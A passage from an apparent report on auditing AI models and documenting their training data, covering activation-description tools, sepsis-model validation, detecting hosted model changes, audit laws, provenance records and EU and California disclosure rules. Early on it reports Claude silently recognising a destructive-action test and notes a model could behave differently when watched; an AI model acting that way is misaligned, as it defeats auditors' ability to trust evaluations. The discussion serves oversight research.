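The descriptions are also often wrong in detail. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they get general topics right about 64% of the time but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. An auditor should treat the descriptions as leads to check by other means.

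Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of a model's activations to investigate a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker, which led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. To find these examples, they needed access to the training data as well as the activations.

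The same tool casts doubt on another of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box audits, that the results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test, though Claude never wrote this in its answers. On real conversations from users who had opted in to training, the figure was below 1%. These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled and graded the descriptions, and they do not show that recognising the test changed Claude's behaviour. But a model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one, and an auditor who sees only its outputs might not notice.

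Researchers can score auditors on planted faults because they know the right answer, but these faults are probably easier to find than many real ones. The auditors in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong, and a small set of documents explained all of it, whereas the asthma fault in the pneumonia model came from thousands of accurate patient records. *AuditBench* also counted an attempt as successful if any of the ten guesses was right. Its scores therefore do not measure false alarms, and an audit that reported nine of them along with one real fault would be of little use to a hospital.

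### Testing a supplier's model on local patients

Most hospitals care more about whether a product works on their patients than about hidden objectives. They can check this through local validation, which means testing the supplier's model on their own cases. This requires only black-box access and a record of the patients' outcomes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

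A sepsis alert is most useful before doctors suspect the disease, but a model can also pick up signs that they already suspect it, such as an order for a blood test. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the Epic model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis. A hospital needs accurate times in its records to run this kind of test.

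It also needs enough patients. With 1,000 discharges, 200 of them followed by readmission, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.04. An auditor could then reject a vendor's claim of 0.85 but not a claim of 0.78. Results for smaller groups are less certain, but they can matter most. The Taiwanese model, for example, did little better than guessing for patients discharged to another facility.

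Local validation can refute a supplier's claim without explaining why the model fell short. The Michigan researchers could measure the shortfall from the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, but they would have needed access to Epic's training data to trace it to particular records.

### When a hosted model changes after the audit

A local test applies to the version of the model that the hospital tested. If the hospital downloads the weights, it can keep that version for as long as it likes. If the model is hosted, its developer can fine-tune it, store its weights at lower precision to save money, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, or change the hidden instructions sent with each request.

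Many services offer endpoints (addresses for sending requests) tied to a named version, which suggests that the model behind them stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that, as a result, third parties rarely check whether it does. The paper's method for checking uses log-probabilities, which vary slightly between identical requests even when the model has not changed, so an auditor has to compare averages over repeated requests.

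Suppose the hospital sends one fixed prompt 50 times on the day of the audit. The log-probability of "yes" averages −1.20 and typically varies by about 0.02 between requests. A month later, another 50 requests average −1.25. The probability has fallen only from 30.1% to 28.7%, too little to notice from reading the answers. But the difference is about twelve times what random variation would typically produce between two such averages, so something has almost certainly changed. In the paper's tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of other methods.

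Only some services provide log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case in which users see only the output. It treats the problem as testing whether the weights have changed between two points in time, and aims to keep both errors and monitoring costs low. Detecting a change does not show whether predictions have improved or worsened. To find out, the hospital has to repeat its local validation, so it should keep a set of cases with known outcomes.

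### Confidential access for outside auditors

Developers have good reasons not to hand their weights and training data to every customer. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to let auditors examine them without taking copies. One is "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor could run any analysis on a model through an interface that does not release the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality like those in other industries.

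Illinois has written some of these arrangements into law, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict notes and copies.

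The developer chooses and pays this auditor, although the law calls it a third party. Cen and Alur would class it as a hired outside auditor, which makes its independence more of a concern. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the findings. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI specialists may lack experience of formal audits.

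Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The law does exempt any unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

California's 2026 laws focus on auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits for compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Their reports must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to them. This would help readers distinguish an audit based on a few thousand queries from one that included the training data. A separate law, SB 813, takes effect in January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework for independent assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's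 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Virginia has ordered a study of auditor licensing, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.

A hospital would learn little about its readmission predictions from an Illinois audit. The safety frameworks under review cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not require the auditor to examine how a model performs on medical records or what patient data it trained on. A hospital that wants an auditor to check those things in a hosted model would have to negotiate access in its own contract.

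## What a data provenance record contains and how it gets lost

Access to training data helps an auditor much less if nobody recorded where the data came from. The files show which text or patients a model learned from, but not who collected the data, whether anyone agreed to its collection, or what a filter removed beforehand. A full provenance record has eight parts, which the table illustrates for a web page used to pretrain a language model and a discharge record used to train a hospital's own model.

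| Part of the record | Web page | Discharge record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address | Record system, patient and stay |
| Collector | Organisation that ran the crawler | Staff who wrote the entry, and the analyst who extracted it |
| Date | Day the crawler copied the page | Days of entry and extraction |
| Licence | Terms set by the page's owner | Any data-use agreement |
| Consent | Whether the site, and anyone the page describes, agreed to this use | Patient's consent, or the legal ground for doing without it |
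| Transformations | Text extraction, filtering, deduplication, tokenising | Removing names, recoding, filling gaps, building the label |
| Share of the final mixture | Weight given to this source, and how often training repeats the page | Number of stays per patient, and any extra weight |
| Order of use | Training steps that used the page | Training steps that used the row |

Licence and consent are separate because the owner of a work is often not the person it describes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the person in a photograph from the photographer, who usually owns it, and from whoever puts it online. A photographer could license a portrait for any use without its subject knowing.

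Engineers often keep only the list of transformations, which they call lineage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats lineage as one part of provenance, which also covers ownership, rights and custody. Leaving out the other parts can be expensive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Under the $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic must delete the pirated collections and certify that it used none of them to train any model it has deployed. A developer can certify this only if it knows which datasets went into which model.

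Provenance also differs from training data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a particular behaviour. A provenance record can show that a page was in the corpus, but not that it affected any answer. Provenance still makes attribution more useful. For example, the method in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) needs the training corpus and each snippet's author and licence to credit the author of code that a model has reproduced.

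A datasheet, another common kind of documentation, describes a dataset as a whole. The *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset*, for example, begins with the reasons for building the dataset. Giving the history of each of several billion items would be impractical in a datasheet. Content Credentials, a labelling standard for media, are signed statements that a camera or image generator attaches to a file. They can show that a model made an image, but not what the model trained on. A screenshot also removes them, so a missing label doesn't show how an image was made.

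### A web page on its way into a language model

Suppose a hospital's website has a leaflet about going home after pneumonia. The leaflet names the nurse who wrote it and gives a review date, and a line at the foot of the page allows only non-commercial copying.

Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages using an automated program called a crawler. A crawler saves each page with its address and the date. A website's terms of service and its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may copy, are at other addresses. Unless the crawler's operator saves those too, the record lacks the permissions that applied that day.

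Extraction software then keeps the main text and discards menus, images and footers. This removes the licence, which was in the footer, and perhaps the nurse's name. Without the licence, the leaflet looks the same as one that anybody may use.

The text then goes through filters, which typically remove low-quality pages and personal details such as addresses. If the leaflet passes, its text does not show which rules it passed or what they changed, and if it fails, the corpus contains no record of it. A crude filter for sexual words might remove hundreds of leaflets on sexual health, and an auditor of the finished corpus would see only that it had few of them. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, proposes recording why data are absent and calls this "exclusion provenance". For a web corpus, that could be as simple as a list of rejected URLs with the rule that rejected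 each.

Deduplication can leave the wrong source in the record. If a commercial health site has copied a hospital's leaflet, the software may keep that copy and delete the original. The record then lists the commercial site as the source. If the hospital later asks the developer to remove everything from its web address, a search for that address will not find the leaflet.

Developers who mix sources decide how much of each to use. Suppose a developer has 800 billion tokens of general web text and 10 billion tokens of medical text, and trains on 400 billion tokens of the general text and 40 billion of the medical text. A document in the general text has a 50% chance of being in the training run, while the model trains on a document in the medical text about four times. The source files are the same whatever proportions the developer chooses, so an auditor also needs the mixing weights.

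Finally, a tokeniser turns the text into numbers, and the developer usually joins documents, cuts them into blocks of equal length and shuffles the blocks. Half the leaflet might end up beside a recipe and the other half beside computer code. Software can turn the numbers back into text, but they don't include the web address. To recover the source or the order of the training data, the developer needs an index linking each block to its documents and training step.

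Most of these losses are avoidable. The developer could attach an eight-byte identifier to each page and keep the address, date and licence in a separate table. The identifier would add less than 0.2% to the size of a 5,000-character page. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a less detailed minimum: the source, collection method and licence of each component of the corpus, the filtering and deduplication policies, and the dataset version used in training. This record would show that the developer used Common Crawl and how it filtered the text, but not that this leaflet had lost its licence.

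### A hospital record on its way into a local model

A discharge record usually has a shorter history. The hospital knows which system the record came from and who was responsible for it, and can often go back to the original. But the hospital's analysts also change the data. They may remove patient identifiers for privacy or recode a measurement, as someone did with the pneumonia patients' heart rates.

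*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows a smaller change through a public file of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic. The file was missing four counts of blood vessels visible on a scan and two results of a heart-imaging test. The book's software filled each gap with the most common value in its column, which raised the file's completeness from 99.9% to 100%. The six filled-in values look the same as the clinic's real measurements, so someone with only the finished file could not pick them out.

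The software also logged each step with its input and output files, so a later user can see that a gap-filling step produced the clean file from the raw one. *SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific datasets, keeps a similar record in a standard format with three kinds of entry: files, the steps that turned one file into another, and the people or systems responsible. Each file also has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which changes if anyone alters the file.

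Anyone can look up the leaflet by its web address, but once the hospital removes the identifiers that link a row to a patient, it cannot find her row if she withdraws consent or a doctor corrects her diagnosis. The hospital can keep the link in a separate, restricted table, though this makes the data less anonymous.

Published medical data often lack provenance records. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, scored four well-known public datasets against it, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three had no record of how each annotation was made. Datasets that predate a standard are bound to score badly on it, and four research datasets are weak evidence about hospitals' private files. Still, anyone training a model on these images would have trouble tracing a wrong label to the person or program that made it.

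### How often licences go missing

Most measurements of what gets lost concern licences, which are easier to check from outside than consent or filtering. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, began with datasets for fine-tuning language models. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 datasets. Annotators gathered every licence stated in papers, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. Finally, they sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adaptations to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted.

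GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, and Hugging Face listed none for 69%. After the annotators traced the licences, about 31% of the datasets still had none. Many existing labels were also wrong. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators confirmed this for 176, found no licence for 164, and found that the other 122 were restricted to non-commercial or academic use. They suspect that contributors often mistook a licence for code for a licence for data.

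The audit accepted dataset creators' licences as valid, although someone who compiled a dataset from other people's posts may have had no right to license it. It also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to develop competing models, but they may not bind people who did not generate the text, so fewer datasets may be restricted than the audit reported.

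*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains in which a dataset trained a model and an application used that model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no stated licence. The widely used language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require adaptations to keep the same terms. Among chains with a licence at every stage, permissive terms carried through from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while no category of stricter licence did so more than 7% of the time.

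A developer may not need a licence if a court considers the training fair use, so a missing restriction is not always a breach. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets, at most 312 of them, accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on a dataset without one. Correcting those records would therefore help many applications. However, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and the study could not trace the rest.

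*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text, which these licences require people to include when they redistribute the work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined Hugging Face's metadata for 554,300 datasets and found a language listed for only 10.2%, though some of the rest are images or tables with no language to list. Every dataset had a creation date, but it was the date its Hugging Face page was created, which may be years after the data was collected.

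### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B kept the web address of every item, a part of the record that many text datasets lose. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022 as a table of 5.85 billion image links and captions taken from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

Because LAION's dataset was public, anyone could check it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel compared hashes of the dataset's images with those of known child sexual abuse material, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new cases. He detected hundreds of known images, and outside organisations confirmed many more. LAION, which had used filters meant to keep such material out, withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

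Eight months later, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset. It had matched the dataset against more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). Downloading the images again to check them would have been illegal, and more than half of those links were probably dead by then. LAION could still match them because it had calculated a hash for every image in early 2023, to guard against someone swapping the image behind a link.

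Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. With 2,236 of these links among 5.85 billion, a random sample of a million would contain none about two-thirds of the time. Thiel could find them because he had access to the whole dataset and knew what to search for.

Outsiders have found other problems in public image data. Hong and colleagues report that one person found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the records was responsible. Hong and colleagues also audited CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions. They estimated that it included at least 136,000 images of résumés and that its face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. Outsiders can't run such an audit on a company's private data, which gives developers a reason to keep data private. *The Algorithmic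 Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their data.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models that had already been trained on it. Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before LAION announced the cleaned version, the company Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face and described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. Neither LAION nor Runway can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and other users have since put copies back on Hugging Face. One of them, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to a file described there as identical to the original.

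The replacement also seems to have made part of the record wrong. Hugging Face lists several IDEFICS models as trained on a cleaned LAION dataset, although their pages show a last update in October 2023, more than ten months before LAION released that dataset. This is probably because the cleaned dataset took over the old one's address, so the models' links now lead to the new version. An auditor relying on this list would wrongly conclude that the models were trained on cleaned data.

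### Sources that change after collection

A website's permissions can change, as well as its content. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a later study for the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains that contributed to the text corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used an internet archive to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers. By April 2024, this share had risen to 5–7%, and to 20–33% for the largest sites.

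C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so its text has stayed the same while sites have changed their permissions. Whether a site's 2024 block on crawling should apply to a copy from 2019 is a legal and ethical question. Longpre and colleagues do not assume that a site without a block had consented. Whatever the answer, developers can apply it to a particular page only if they recorded when they collected the page and what the site's rules were at the time.

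The collector matters too, because many sites block some crawlers and allow others. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens, and those that blocked Common Crawl's held 13.3%. A site could therefore block OpenAI's crawler while Common Crawl copied the same pages into an archive that any developer can download.

A web address is of little use once the page disappears. Datasets such as LAION-5B contain links rather than images, so two developers who download the images a year apart will get somewhat different sets. A hash can show whether an image has changed, but recovering a deleted image requires a saved copy, and the image's owner may have objected to anyone keeping one.

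If a doctor corrects a diagnosis in a hospital record in June, a training file extracted in May still has the old one. An auditor needs the extraction date to see why the two disagree, because otherwise the old diagnosis looks like a copying error.

### Text written by another model

Synthetic data is data that a model generated. Suppose the hospital has too few patients with a rare disease and uses a hosted model to write 5,000 invented discharge notes to train on. The hospital can record the model's name and version, the prompt, the settings, the date and the terms of service. But the model's own training data is also part of the notes' history, and the hospital has no record of it, so it cannot tell whether the notes draw on MIMIC-IV. The notes may also pass on some of the model's tendencies and errors.

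The six invented values in the Cleveland file are much easier to trace than a generated note, because anyone with the raw file can count the entries in a column and get the same most common value. Nobody can recalculate a generated note from its sources this way, even with a fully open model. With such a model, the hospital could point to the published training corpus, but it would need attribution methods to identify the documents behind one note, and those methods give estimates.

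Synthetic data was already common in 2023. In the datasets Mahari and colleagues examined, 45.5% of those restricted to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. Developers who used synthetic data did not always pass on the terms attached to the model that generated it. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a programming model licensed for commercial use even though it was trained on OpenAI output that came with restrictions.

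The source is even easier to lose when generated text goes online. If the hospital published its invented notes without a label, a crawler would correctly record the hospital's web address, the date and perhaps the licence. A developer who trained on those notes would have no sign that a model wrote them, and might mistake them for records of real patients.

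## What developers disclose about their training data

A developer can keep a detailed provenance record without publishing it, so a hospital choosing between hosted models depends on what each developer discloses. Researchers first proposed standard forms for voluntary disclosure, and the EU and California have since made some disclosure compulsory.

### Datasheets and model cards

In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, an idea they took from electronics manufacturers, who describe each component they sell. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists the datasheet's seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. In a datasheet for its 40,000 discharge records, the hospital would explain why it assembled them, what each row contains, how analysts extracted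 and altered the data, what the file is suitable for, who may have a copy, and who corrects mistakes.

A model card, a format introduced in 2019, is a shorter document about a finished model. It covers the model's intended uses, its training and test data, its test results (ideally reported separately for different groups of people) and its known limits. A card for the Taiwanese readmission model could have included a warning that the model did little better than guessing for patients discharged to another facility.

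The people who build a dataset can answer most of a datasheet's questions if they write down the answers as they work. Whoever replaced the pneumonia patients' normal heart rates with zeros could have explained this in one line of the datasheet's preprocessing section. Someone who has only the finished file can count the rows and look for gaps, but has to guess why the data looks the way it does. Even the people who built a web corpus cannot say whether each page's author agreed to its use.

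Many developers don't fill in these forms. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card. Tools for documenting datasets have multiplied, but *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reports that adoption has stagnated. This may be partly because dataset creators' working conditions give them little reason to spend days on a form that nobody requires. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators and found that they had limited resources, took shortcuts in compiling data and checking its quality, and felt ambivalent about who was accountable for the result.

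### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which are broadly foundation models, to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement also covers open-source developers, who can be exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that all these developers must use. They must publish the summary by the day a model enters the EU market, or by August 2027 if the model entered before 2 August 2025.

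The first part of the template covers the developer, the model, and any earlier model that the developer modified to make it. It also covers the languages in the data, the latest collection date, and the kinds of media, with a size range for each kind. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls in the same range as a model trained on 50 trillion.

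The second part covers sources. How much the developer must reveal depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the developer used any, and the kinds of media |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if the public already knows of them, otherwise a general description |
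| Pages collected by the developer's own crawlers | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
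| Anything else, such as digitised books or human-written examples | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used for that medium. A developer that trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 150 billion tokens. MIMIC-IV, the research dataset of hospital records, is far smaller. A developer could therefore fill in the template completely and still leave a hospital unable to tell whether the developer had trained the model on MIMIC-IV.

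The rule about domains has a similar gap, because it covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl, and the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. A developer that takes all its web text from Common Crawl has to name and link to it, but does not have to list any websites. Even a developer with its own crawler can leave out 90% of the domains, and a small hospital's website is likely to be among them. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

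In the last part of the template, the developer explains how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. The template does not require the developer to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. A summary therefore entirely omits each source's share of the final mixture and the order in which the model was trained on the data, which are two of the eight parts of a provenance record.

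### What California requires

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since the start of 2022. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces from the statute. The EU template overlaps with some of them:

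| California's topic | Closest question in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | The list of sources described above |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if need be | One of three size ranges for each medium |
| 4. Types of data points, or of labels | Types of content and languages |
| 5. Whether any data has copyright, trademark or patent protection | How the developer respected opt-outs |
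| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Whether it trained on user data |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data | How it removed illegal content |
| 10. When collection took place, and whether it continues | Crawl dates and latest collection date |
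| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Which models generated it |

California's questions are broader, but a developer can answer several of them with a yes or no. The law firm publication Conventus Law points out that the statute does not define "high-level". According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure names broad groups of sources, such as public material and data from partners, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A hospital that put a leaflet about pneumonia on its website would learn from this only that the leaflet might be in the training data.

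Neither law would make the hospital publish anything about its readmission model, because the model generates no text and has only one purpose. California's definition of the public also excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a hospital there could build a generative model for its doctors without disclosing the training data. The public may therefore learn less about a locally trained system than about GPT or Claude, even though the hospital can learn far more about it.

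### A transparency index with changing questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, has scored major developers since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each piece of information a company disclosed. Of the 100 points, 34 are for information about the resources used to build the company's main model, 30 are for the model itself, and 36 are for how people use it. Twenty of the 34 are about data, such as the five largest sources of licensed data or the mix of languages. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

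The large fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the questions also changed. Of the 100 questions, nine stayed the same, 36 were altered and 55 were new. Many became harder. In earlier years, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as loosely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had trained for. Some became easier, since companies now had to name only their top five data sources instead of all of them.

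The mix of companies assessed had also changed. The 2025 index included DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so their inclusion accounts for nearly half of the fall.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies can use these reports to publish information for the first time, and these new disclosures produced much of the rise in 2024. For companies that declined, the researchers had to search public documents, with help from an AI agent.

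Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Still, the low scores in 2025 are better evidence of limited disclosure than the fall from 2024. Companies averaged 9.2 of the 34 points about resources. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A hospital would want to know this before trusting a hosted model's strong results on MIMIC-IV.

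### How the EU summaries score

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for the summaries that the AI Act requires and grades them. By January 2026 it had found five documents, one of which was not labelled a public summary. In August, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 39 summaries and another 20 models that appeared to need one but had none that the lab could find. By early December the figures were 80 and 46, so developers had published many more summaries, but the share of models without one had not fallen. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and it may have overlooked some that were published.

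The lab grades each summary against 242 metrics, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. Each metric scores 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and more important metrics count for more. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade. The lab averages the scores within each section of the template and then across sections, so an omission among the 14 metrics on user data can lower the grade more than one among the 54 on general information.

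Six of the 64 graded summaries received an A or A+ for transparency. They came from small or public-interest developers: Pleias, OpenLLM France, Aleph Alpha and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI scored above C+ for transparency or usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the joint summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both, although anyone can download its weights.

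Part of this gap comes from the scoring method. Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional questions as compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more, so a developer could answer everything the law requires and still lose points. They also skip questions that do not apply, which helps developers with simple data. Bria AI trained an image model entirely on licensed data. The template has very few questions about such data, and Bria's summary scored 94.74% for usefulness. A large company with its own crawlers, user data and private suppliers has many more questions to answer.

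It also has more staff to answer them, and some of the poor answers have nothing to do with complexity. In the lowest-graded document, for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document as a public summary.

The grades also say nothing about whether a developer has told the truth, because the lab has only the documents to work from.

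### IBM's near-perfect score and missing summaries

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 index, the highest score in the index's history. This equals the sum of the top scores achieved in the three groups of questions, so IBM must have earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model. Yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models (4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2) as missing a summary.

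Both findings can be right. Wan and colleagues scored Granite 3.3 for the index. It was already IBM's main model in May 2025, so it does not need an EU summary until August 2027. They also gave credit for information in IBM's report to them, whereas the lab looks for a specific document about each model. IBM may have published similar information about its newer models in another form, or the lab may have missed the summaries. If the summaries do not exist, IBM has probably broken a rule that competitors with much vaguer disclosures have at least tried to follow.

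A hospital therefore can't learn from IBM's score what is known about the data behind Granite 4.2. A C grade for a competitor's summary doesn't prove that the competitor is more open, either. The hospital would do better to ask IBM for data documentation on the exact version it plans to use.

### What the summaries leave out

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, developers' summaries repeatedly left out the same details. Most developers, for example, said they had used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl periodically releases a new archive covering different pages. If a developer named the archives it used, a hospital could look up its pneumonia leaflet in their public indexes. Finding it there would show that the developer had obtained the page, though a filter might have removed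 it before training.

The lab found no developer that listed the domains its crawlers had visited, although the template explicitly calls for them. Some developers, including Mistral, did not give the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them in robots.txt. In their summaries, none of the developers mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. In the illegal content section of its summary for Grok, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

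Other answers were too vague to use. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Neither statement commits the company to anything about a particular model. Google issued single documents for whole families of models, even where the models' training differed significantly. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab notes that the omission might be legal if Luna is the base for Sol and the two are similar enough.

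Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, should host every summary on one website and have developers submit them through an online form. This would be cheap, and it would let readers check whether a summary they can't find exists.

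The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It is now investigating whether developers' summaries comply, according to the AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv. The AI Office can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but the European Commission has said that it will not check whether specific works were in the training data. The AI Office should therefore be able to penalise a developer easily for omitting the list of domains, but it probably wouldn't notice if the list left out one embarrassing website.

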